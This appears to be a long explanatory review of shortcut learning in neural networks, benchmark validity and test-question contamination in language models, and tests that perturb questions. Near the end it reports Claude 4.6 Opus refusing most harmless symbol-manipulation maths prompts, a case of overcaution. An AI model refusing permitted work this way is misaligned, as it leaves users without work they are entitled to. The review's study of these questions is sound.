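It also uncovered a shortcut in the deep network, which had ignored the tag. The network accepted only square pictures, so the developers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at their edges. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

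Heatmaps can suggest that a network uses a shortcut, but they are less reliable as proof. The scores add up to the network's output, but countless other ways of dividing the output would give the same total, so the total doesn't show that the method has divided it correctly. Different methods can also highlight different things. In Breakout, relevance propagation highlighted the tunnel in the bricks, but sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed, did not.

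A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are, but not why they matter. Relevance on a horse's flank could reflect its shape, colour or texture. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that heatmaps can miss a network's reliance on an object's size or on the colours of the whole picture, and cannot highlight something absent. People can also manipulate explanations. In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek (2025) describe an attack on a classifier that presents similar examples to explain its answers. After subtle changes to a picture of a bird, the classifier presented examples of cars.

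The edited photographs are therefore better evidence about the source tag than the heatmap that led to them. Removing the tag and adding it elsewhere changed the answer in both directions, much as Pfungst changed Hans's answers by controlling what the questioner knew.

### Networks with equal scores

Two networks with the same score may reach their answers in different ways, so finding out how one does it does not show how the other does. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do about equally well on held-out data. These networks may behave very differently on other data, and which one the procedure produces is arbitrary.

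In some cases, a network can get the best possible test score only by using the shortcut. Doctors sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous, and one network relied on these marks. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, in which case a network would have to use the ink to get the best score. When training is underspecified, by contrast, a network that ignores the shortcut could score just as well, but the training procedure does not favor it.

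D'Amour and colleagues explain the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person transmits the disease and $D$ is how long the person stays infectious. If $\beta$ is 0.3 a day and $D$ is 10 days, the rate is 0.2. If $\beta$ is 0.7 and $D$ is 2 days, it is also 0.2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but in the first about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second less than 5%. More data from the early weeks would hardly help to choose between them.

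To look for the same problem in deep networks, the researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, a number that determines chance details of training such as the starting weights. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on ImageNet. The researchers then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that an ordinary held-out test does not cover. Some compare accuracy across subgroups, some use data that differs from the training data in a known way, and others change one detail of an input and check whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

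D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with nearly equal test scores performed differently on such tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Unsuitable training data alone would not explain this, because it should have made all the networks fail in the same way. The researchers also found the problem in linear models. They built 1,000 that predicted pressure inside the eye from genetic data, and all did about equally well on people from the mainly British group that supplied the training data. Accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both and 0 would mean no relationship.

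A hospital that retrains its network therefore cannot assume that the new version will pass the stress tests the old one passed, even if both score the same on held-out records. Biecek and Samek grade evaluation on a scale from 0 to 5, with a random split into training and test data at level 2. Level 3 requires data from a different period, place or device, and levels 4 and 5 require a deliberate search for inputs that make the model fail.

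### Chest X-rays and silent recordings

Models trained on medical data are especially prone to learning shortcuts, because sick and healthy people are often scanned in different places. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) simulated the shortage of COVID-19 X-rays in the early months of the pandemic. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, none of which showed COVID-19, with 535 from a public collection on GitHub. Of the GitHub images, 342 showed the disease and 193 did not.

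A simple classifier was trained to detect COVID-19 from the outputs of PubMedCLIP, a network that had learned to match medical images with their captions. The classifier's accuracy on images with the disease and its accuracy on images without it averaged 88.6%. But every positive image came from GitHub, so any sign of where an image came from helped to predict the diagnosis. In the test set, the classifier correctly cleared all 45 healthy images from the National Institutes of Health, but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 GitHub images without the disease, a false alarm rate of 40%.

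With only 25 images, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 23% to 59%. Even so, the difference from 0 out of 45 is unlikely to be due to chance. Anyone who did not know the images' sources would have seen only an overall false alarm rate of 14% and missed the difference.

The researchers extended relevance propagation to pairs of images to show which parts made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 images, the similarity came from text-like markings on both scans. Similarly, Haynes and colleagues found that covering the lungs did not affect the performance of some COVID-19 classifiers.

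PubMedCLIP's training was unsupervised, in that nobody labelled its images with diagnoses. Developers often build many products on one such network, and all of them can inherit its shortcuts. Kauffmann and colleagues found similar problems in general-purpose networks, including CLIP and Barlow Twins. CLIP's accuracy at telling types of truck apart fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when every picture had the same logo. Barlow Twins' accuracy on types of fish fell from 83.1% to 75.6% on pictures that also contained people, while the accuracy of a network trained on labelled pictures fell by only 2 points on the same fish.

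They attribute these shortcuts more to the training method than to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and words printed in a picture make that easier. Barlow Twins learns to match different crops of the same picture, and it can often do so using only a person in the middle.

Voice recordings have similar problems. Several research groups have trained programs to detect illnesses from speech. Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that one such program could identify Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of a widely used set of recordings. Jouaiti and Ma repeated the test on five other collections in *All I Hear is Noise?* (2026). They used a deep network, wav2vec 2.0, to turn the sound into numbers, and a classifier built from decision trees to sort them. They measured success with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false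 alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

In a collection of speakers with and without dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, the score was 0.90 on silence alone and 0.87 on the full recordings. However, the collection has only 15 speakers, so the test covered about three of them. For depression, the score was 0.74 on both, but a program that labeled everyone healthy would score about 0.66. In one collection of people with and without Parkinson's disease, the score was only 0.46 on silence, compared with 0.74 on speech.

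The clearest result came from a collection in which every speaker had a stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma tried to identify where each recording was made instead of who had a disorder. They scored 0.89 using only the silence in the recordings. Background sound evidently carries enough information to identify a room or a microphone. If patients and healthy volunteers are recorded in different rooms or with different microphones, a program can learn to recognize those differences instead of the illness.

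### Attempts at repair

Researchers can sometimes remove a shortcut once they know what it is. Kauffmann and colleagues deleted the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, and its accuracy on trucks with the logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. They also examined a program that detects faulty products by comparing pictures with stored examples, and which is not a deep network. It relied partly on fine-grained noise. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, the share of faults it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring every picture slightly before the comparison restored most of the lost performance.

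Delzer and Bender compared five more general methods:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives extra weight to the groups of images on which it does worst.
- P-ClArC finds the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut and replaces it with its average value in images without the shortcut.
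- RR-ClArC looks for the same pattern, but retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher, who could be a human expert, then judges whether the right answer has really changed. If it has not, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label.

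The researchers deliberately made the conditions hard by including only eight training images from each rare group, such as bright squares on bright backgrounds, in most of the nine datasets. For six of the nine datasets, the table gives the average accuracy over all four combinations of answer and shortcut. For the first four methods, the researchers supplied correct labels showing which images contained the shortcut.

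| Task | Shortcut | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling or not | Watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond or not | Gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
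| Cancer in tissue, weaker correlation | Hospital's colour cast | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Growth stage of egg follicles | Size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets. Both researchers had helped to develop it, and the comparison favoured it because its teacher was a second network trained on data without the shortcut. A hospital would need an expert to judge the altered images instead. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse pictures that the network had already memorised, although its designers recommend fresh ones.

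Even the best repairs only partly worked. After CFKD, accuracy on the hardest group in the smiling task rose from 7.3% to 51.2%, about the same as guessing. On the second cancer dataset, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and reduced accuracy on the hardest group from 42.1% to 36.2%.

Four of the five methods also need labels showing which images contain the shortcut, and in practice these may not exist. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain the labels by clustering heatmaps. This worked almost perfectly for background brightness, but they could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets. For blond hair, the analysis grouped pictures by background colour instead of gender. Automatic grouping rarely worked, so they had to pick out most clusters by eye, knowing what they were looking for.

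Having few images from rare groups makes it difficult to check a repair, as well as to find the shortcut. In most of these datasets, only two held-out images from each rare group were available for choosing between repaired versions, so a single image could change the measured accuracy for that group by 50 percentage points.

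## What benchmark scores measure, and leaked test questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A model may score 90% on a mathematics benchmark and still be unable to do mathematics, although people commonly conclude from such a score that it can. The model may have relied on shortcuts, the questions may cover too little of the subject, the answer key may contain mistakes, the developer may have published only its best results, or the model may have seen the questions in training.

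### From a score to an ability

Psychologists faced this problem first. They can't measure openness to experience directly, the way they can measure height, so they infer it from answers to questionnaires. They call such a trait a construct, and a test has construct validity if it really measures the construct it is meant to measure. Kearns traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl and explains its two core requirements. Convergent validity requires tests of the same ability to give similar results, and discriminant validity requires them to agree less closely with tests of other abilities. A model that does well on one mathematics benchmark should therefore do well on another. But if its mathematics scores tracked its geography trivia scores as closely as they tracked each other, they would not be evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

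Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked both requirements in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and comparing how each benchmark ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as with each other. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often agreed weakly or not at all. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, two benchmarks were more likely to agree if a language model graded the answers to both than if they tested the same concept.

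BBQ, one of the bias benchmarks, seems to measure reasoning ability rather than bias. In a typical question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one with poor reading comprehension. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings from reasoning benchmarks more closely than those from other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

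Benchmark designers often do not look for such problems. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two experts reviewing the same article agreed only moderately.

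The review also found that 12.3% of benchmarks used only questions from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27.0% used some. Questions chosen this way can leave out much of a subject. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score does not show that a model can handle larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

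### Wrong answer keys and selective reporting

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in public software projects. The model gets the report and the code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI had three experts check each task before it published the set in 2024.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check by OpenAI. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some hidden tests accepted only one way of writing a correct repair. For example, one required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description. Others tested for features that were not in the description.

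That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full set. A model that repaired everything correctly but could not guess the hidden requirements would score about 84% at most. The best published score was already 80.9%, so better programming could raise it only slightly. A score well above 84% would be reason to suspect that the model had memorised the repairs.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026 after auditing 731 tasks and finding about 30% of them broken, according to *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), an article from the software vendor Hyrax. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a separate audit that estimated 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. Expert review evidently does not guarantee a sound answer key, especially when software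 marks the answers.

Selective reporting can mislead even if every answer is marked correctly. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each score independently with a standard error of 1.5 points. The best of the ten will score about 2.3 points above its true level on average. If the developer publishes only that result, the model will have an unfair advantage over a rival tested only once. Kearns cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that selective reporting by commercial developers had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard.

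### How test questions get into training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list four routes:

- A program that collects web pages for training copies the benchmark's own files.
- Blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions repeat the questions.
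- Developers fine-tune a model, that is, train it further, on collections of questions and answers that include benchmark items.
- Someone adds the questions deliberately to raise the score.

SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed because its tasks come from public projects that many developers use to train models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, to see whether they would reveal details they had not been given. All three reproduced repairs or parts of task descriptions. For one task, Gemini gave the exact code change from the identification number alone.

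Developers can also start from a contaminated model without knowing it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Across 20 benchmarks, some of these models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the models' ranking. This correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of those questions without the leak.

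### Searching for overlapping text

The most direct way to check for leaked questions is to search the training data for them. Developers usually look for runs of text that appear in both the test and the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Outsiders can rarely do this, because most developers keep their training data private. Reddy and Karmakar instead searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They found 13.8% of the questions online with much of the same wording and the correct answer. But a web page may never have entered a model's training data, and a search engine can miss pages that did.

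Text matching also misses reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call these semantic duplicates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, meaning training examples from which a model could learn to solve a test question, even if they share little of its wording. For example, one test task is to write a program that turns a list containing other lists into a single flat list. The training data contained another program for the same job, with different variable names and a different description.

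Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such duplicates in the training data of the language model Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They used a network to convert each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, found the training texts closest to each test question, and had a language model judge whether they were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set from programming contests. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

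These percentages depend on a generous definition of a duplicate and an imperfect judge. The definition includes standard exercises such as flattening a list, which a student could practise without cheating. The judge examined at least 100 candidates for each problem. If it wrongly accepted 1% of them, 63% of problems would appear to have a duplicate even if none did. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, but the CodeForces figure is still uncertain. The MBPP figure is more reliable because about 40% of the closest matches counted as duplicates.

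### Comparing old questions with new ones

Researchers can check for leaked questions without searching the training data by writing a new test of the same kind. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the new ones, it may have memorised the public ones. Reddy and Karmakar describe one such test, MMLU-CF, on which models scored lower than on MMLU and ranked in a different order. But the new questions must be as difficult as the public ones, or the gap will reflect difficulty as well as memorisation.

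Contamination can also raise scores on the new questions, which is a larger problem. To test this, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning problems. They made four semantic duplicates of each problem in one half of the set and mixed these 500 examples into 9,500 ordinary ones. This gave four duplicates per problem in 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate for MBPP. They fine-tuned three small models on the mixture and compared them with versions fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary examples. The table shows how many percentage points higher the contaminated versions scored after ten passes through the data.

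| Model | Problems with duplicates | Problems without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 15.3 | 11.4 |

Most of the gain carried over to problems whose duplicates the models had never seen. Comparing old and new questions would have detected only the difference between the two columns. Part of Olmo 3's gain came from the uncontaminated version getting worse during training, from 57.4% to 51.0% on the second half of the benchmark. The experiment also concentrated duplicates of half the benchmark in one small dataset, where they made up 5% of the examples, so the effect in a large commercial model could be quite different.

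Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it extends to new questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. In a separate experiment, training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR raised its accuracy on the other half from 66.0% to about 87%. Its score on TrueDetective, a related test, stayed near 28%, but guessing gives about 24%, so that test may have been too hard to reveal an improvement. With MBPP, the gain did transfer to another programming test, HumanEval, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. Practice on similar problems can evidently teach either a format or a more general skill, and the score on the practiced benchmark does not distinguish them.

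### Rewording and deleting parts of the question

A third approach is to reword public questions and see whether a model's accuracy falls. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions so that they described key people or ideas indirectly instead of naming them. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B, all older models by the end of 2026. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Llama's and Qwen's scores each fell by 14.6 points, while GPT-4o's rose by 0.6 points.

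This is weak evidence of memorisation, because an indirect description can make a question harder even for someone who has never seen the original. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored only 29.2% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem in how the researchers ran the model or read its answers.

Rewording questions can also miss contamination, because a model that has memorised a solution may still recognise the problem. *CleanScore* (2026) measured how much a rewording test can detect by deliberately contaminating four models with the public wording of 100 questions. It concludes that if accuracy does not fall on the reworded questions, this limits how much the exact wording could have helped, but puts a much weaker limit on contamination as a whole.

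Hiding part of a question tests memory more directly. Reddy and Karmakar removed one wrong option from each of the 513 questions, told the models which option was right, and asked them to supply the missing text. In another test, they removed a word from the question. Their rule flagged 72.5% of questions as memorised on average, but the models could have completed many of these without having memorised them. Predicting a missing word from its context is close to what language models learn to do, and a model that knows a subject will often guess a technical term. The models reproduced a wrong option exactly in 14.2% of cases, which is stronger evidence of memorisation. Even so, a model can guess the missing option if the options follow a pattern, such as "I only", "II only" and "both".

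Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, damaged whole questions. In the control condition, one copy of a model passed on each of 100 multiple-choice questions as fully as it could, and a second copy answered from that message. In the other conditions, between one and nine copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material, and the answering copy used all their messages. The researchers expected damage to lower the scores, so they treated any improvement as a sign that fragments of the question had triggered a memory of it.

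They tested 12 models, including versions of Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Seed. Five models beat their control scores with one damaged message, and ten did with eight messages. With nine messages, 180 of 1,200 answers changed from wrong to right and 116 from right to wrong, a net gain of 5.3 percentage points.

Something other than memory could also explain the result. The nine damaged messages may together contain everything in the question, and they give the model nine different readings of it, while the control condition gave it only one message. Song and colleagues assume that this advantage is small. They could have tested this by giving the model nine undamaged messages, or by repeating the experiment with questions written after its training ended. Without such a control, the result shows that the models respond differently to repeated, altered questions, but not that they had seen the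 originals.

### Inferring abilities from many scores

Any one benchmark may be flawed, but a researcher who has many can look for abilities that explain the pattern across all of them. Psychologists do this with latent factor models. If $x$ is a list of one language model's scores on several tests, a latent factor model assumes that

$$x = Lf + e,$$

where $f$ lists the model's hidden abilities, $L$ records how strongly each test depends on each ability, and $e$ contains errors peculiar to each test, such as those caused by a confusing format. The entries of $L$ are called loadings. Suppose two tests depend on a single ability, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7. If all quantities are on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between the tests will be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The statistical procedure works in the other direction, from the observed correlations to the loadings.

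Applied to language models, this method tends to find one dominant ability that affects almost every test. Ilić and Gignac (2024) called it "artificial general ability". Kearns suspects that it largely reflects model size, since models with more parameters usually do better at everything.

Scaling laws take size as their starting point. Owen (2024) predicted benchmark scores from it with an S-shaped curve, which Kearns writes as

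$$\text{score} = c + \frac{1-c}{1+\exp[-a(\log n - b)]}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of parameters, $c$ is the score from guessing, $b$ is the difficulty of the test and $a$ is how steeply scores rise. Ruan and colleagues (2024) replaced size with a few weighted combinations of benchmark scores, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and used them to predict performance on other tasks. Their method has no separate term for errors specific to one test, which can therefore end up in the estimates of ability.

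Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches:

$$f = w\log n + \varepsilon, \qquad x' = Lf + e.$$

In the first equation, size can influence each ability by a different amount, $w$, without fully determining it. The second equation links abilities to scores, as in a latent factor model, after transforming the scores to account for guessing and the S-shaped curve.

Kearns fitted the structured model to the scores of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary latent factor model attributed 72% of the variation shared between tasks to one factor. The structured model attributed 41%, 36% and 14% of this variation to three factors. The first was strongest in simple counting and reading tasks, the second in tasks such as logical deduction and sarcasm, and the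 third in tasks with many steps to track.

Leaving out size but keeping the transformed scores gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the S-shaped curve seems to explain most of the change. Kearns instead credits the inclusion of size with showing that the dominant factor was an illusion.

As a stricter test, Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of models on the missing task to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the method of Ruan and colleagues and 3.561 for size alone. It predicted scores better than size alone on all 19 tasks, which is good evidence that a model's scores on some tasks help predict its scores on others, beyond what its size predicts.

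Its advantage over the method of Ruan and colleagues is much less certain. It had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 18% of the time if the two methods were equally likely to win each task. About 70% of the difference in average error came from a single task, and the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.637$). All the tasks were multiple-choice and rather artificial. The leaderboard that supplied the scores closed in March 2025 because its tests did not cover newer models' reasoning and work as agents, so the three factors may not describe those models' abilities. Correlations alone also cannot show that the factors cause the scores.

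### What scores can still support

A carefully designed test can measure something distinct. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for declining harmful requests, so a model could do well by declining everything. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch this, using harmless requests that an overcautious model might reject. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored higher on refusal tended to score lower on over-refusal, as the designers would expect. They also found clearer evidence for this pair of concepts than for any other that separate abilities were needed to explain the models' answers.

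Even a contaminated benchmark may retain some useful questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to leak, so most of the remaining information comes from difficult questions that few people have copied. Spiesberger and colleagues found some support for this, since easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates. They recommend replacing questions regularly and reporting results on a related benchmark alongside the main one, to show whether a gain extends beyond a single test.

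Keeping a test private reduces the risk of leaks, but it prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the answer key. OpenAI favours privately written tests such as GDPval, in which professionals write tasks from their own fields and trained reviewers grade the results. Human grading avoids some of the faults of automatic tests, but it is expensive.

Scores best predict performance in real use when the questions resemble the work. In OpenAI's view, SWE-bench Verified, which used real bug reports, was a strong signal of progress when it was new. A hospital that draws fresh test questions at random from its own records can rely on the same-distribution guarantee without needing a theory of general ability.

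Song and colleagues point out that many practical uses resemble examinations, with standard instructions and a fixed answer format, so skill at such tests has some value in itself. Spiesberger and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own work, that shallow generalisation may be enough for most users if developers train models on examples of every common task. Shallow generalisation would be much less useful for an uncommon task, for which neither the training data nor the benchmark is likely to contain close examples.

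## Tests that alter or withhold part of the question

Rewording a public question can help show whether a model has memorised it. Altering questions can also show more broadly what a model's answers depend on. The model's answer should stay the same if a change doesn't affect the right answer, and change to match if it does. If someone removes information that the question depends on, the model should say that it cannot answer.

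A network that recommends drug doses should give the same dose if a clerk changes the patient's name, and usually a different one if the clerk changes the patient's weight. If the weight is missing, the network should prompt for it.

### Names, numbers and irrelevant remarks

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the set, and tested 25 models. They also made versions with extra clauses that add steps to the calculation, and versions with a remark that sounds relevant but is not. The table shows the percentage of problems that four of the models solved.

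| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one problem with an irrelevant remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate the steps of similar problems in their training data rather than reasoning formally.

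Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on the 50 versions of the test were more than 12 points apart. The researchers say that nobody would expect such variation from a pupil who understood the mathematics, but they did not test any pupils. The 50 scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, which is less than the 4.1 points expected from a model with an independent 79% chance of solving each problem. A pupil who made occasional slips could therefore easily vary this much.

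The drop from the original problems to the new versions is also uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact, and so found most of the drops statistically significant. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the original problems are a sample too. Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a drop of 5.9 points could be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues now accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but defend their own.

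Even a real drop in performance can have several causes. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that one model seemed to have trouble with larger numbers but not with the reasoning. For two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the only explanation it found was that they were repeating patterns from their training data. Both did worse on the new versions only when given the original instructions.

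The effect of irrelevant remarks is far too large to be due to chance, but some of the remarks are ambiguous, though the one in the kiwi problem is not. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A reader could reasonably assume that the donation matters to the answer.

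The LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes that people still often cite the 2024 results. Later models are less easily distracted. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that distracting context caused a collapse in GPT-4o-mini, but not in the newer o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) found that much of the accuracy lost to irrelevant remarks comes from stray numbers, which a model can mistake for part of the sum. Irrelevant remarks of the GSM-Symbolic kind cut accuracy by roughly 10 points. Filler of similar length that contained a number cut it by 5 to 7 points, and filler without digits had no detectable effect, so the extra length did not explain the drop.

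Other surface changes still lower scores. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors to questions at a rate of 10%. GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode lost an average of 14.7 points, more than any other leading system in the study, and scores fell more on GSM8K than on a reading test. Misspelling a word breaks it into unfamiliar tokens, which could explain the loss. Such a test is fair only if the errors don't affect the numbers, because a mistyped digit changes the right answer.

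*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from the AIME competition in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's score fell by only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while the scores of openly available models fell far more. Gemini solved 99% of one set of problems when the text snaked horizontally, but 65% when the same text snaked vertically. Qwen3, an openly available model, solved 16% with the horizontal layout and about 1% with the vertical one. The mathematics was the same in both layouts, so the difference comes from reading the problem.

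Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell by 52% on the same benchmark, mainly because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Counting refusals as wrong answers can make a cautious model look unable to do the mathematics.

### Problems with changed rules

Changing a rule tests whether a model can apply a method or only knows the usual results. In base-nine addition, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine instead of ten. In 27 + 62, the right column, 7 + 2, makes nine, which is written as 0 with 1 carried. The left column, 2 + 6 + 1, also makes nine, so the answer is 100. A model that relies on familiar base-ten sums will answer 89.

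*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes such a task as a function $f_w : X \to Y$, where $w$ is the set of background assumptions. The input $x$ stays the same while $w$ changes:

$$f_{\text{ten}}(27+62) = 89, \qquad f_{\text{nine}}(27+62) = 100.$$

Wu and colleagues created 11 such tasks for *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) and tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. They call the altered versions counterfactual because the models must answer as if a familiar assumption were false. The models did substantially worse on these than on the ordinary versions, but usually better than chance.

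A model might fail because it has not understood the new rule, so the researchers also asked easier questions about the rule itself. For base nine, they might ask which number comes after 8. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the tasks, so misunderstanding the instructions explains little of the gap.

The results are consistent with the models using a mixture of general method and familiar routine. Guessing would almost never produce the right three-digit sum, so a model that often succeeds in base nine must be doing more than recalling base-ten answers. But if it used a single method that worked the same way in any base, it should have done about equally well in both. People have had far more practice in base ten and would also make more mistakes in base nine, so the gap alone does not distinguish the models from people who understand addition. The models tested are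 also several generations old.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used invented languages in which familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. They described each language in English, without examples of correct output, and collected 50 answers per task from GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, which they ran both with and without written reasoning. They were arguing against a strong form of the "stochastic parrot" view, which holds that superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything a language model does.

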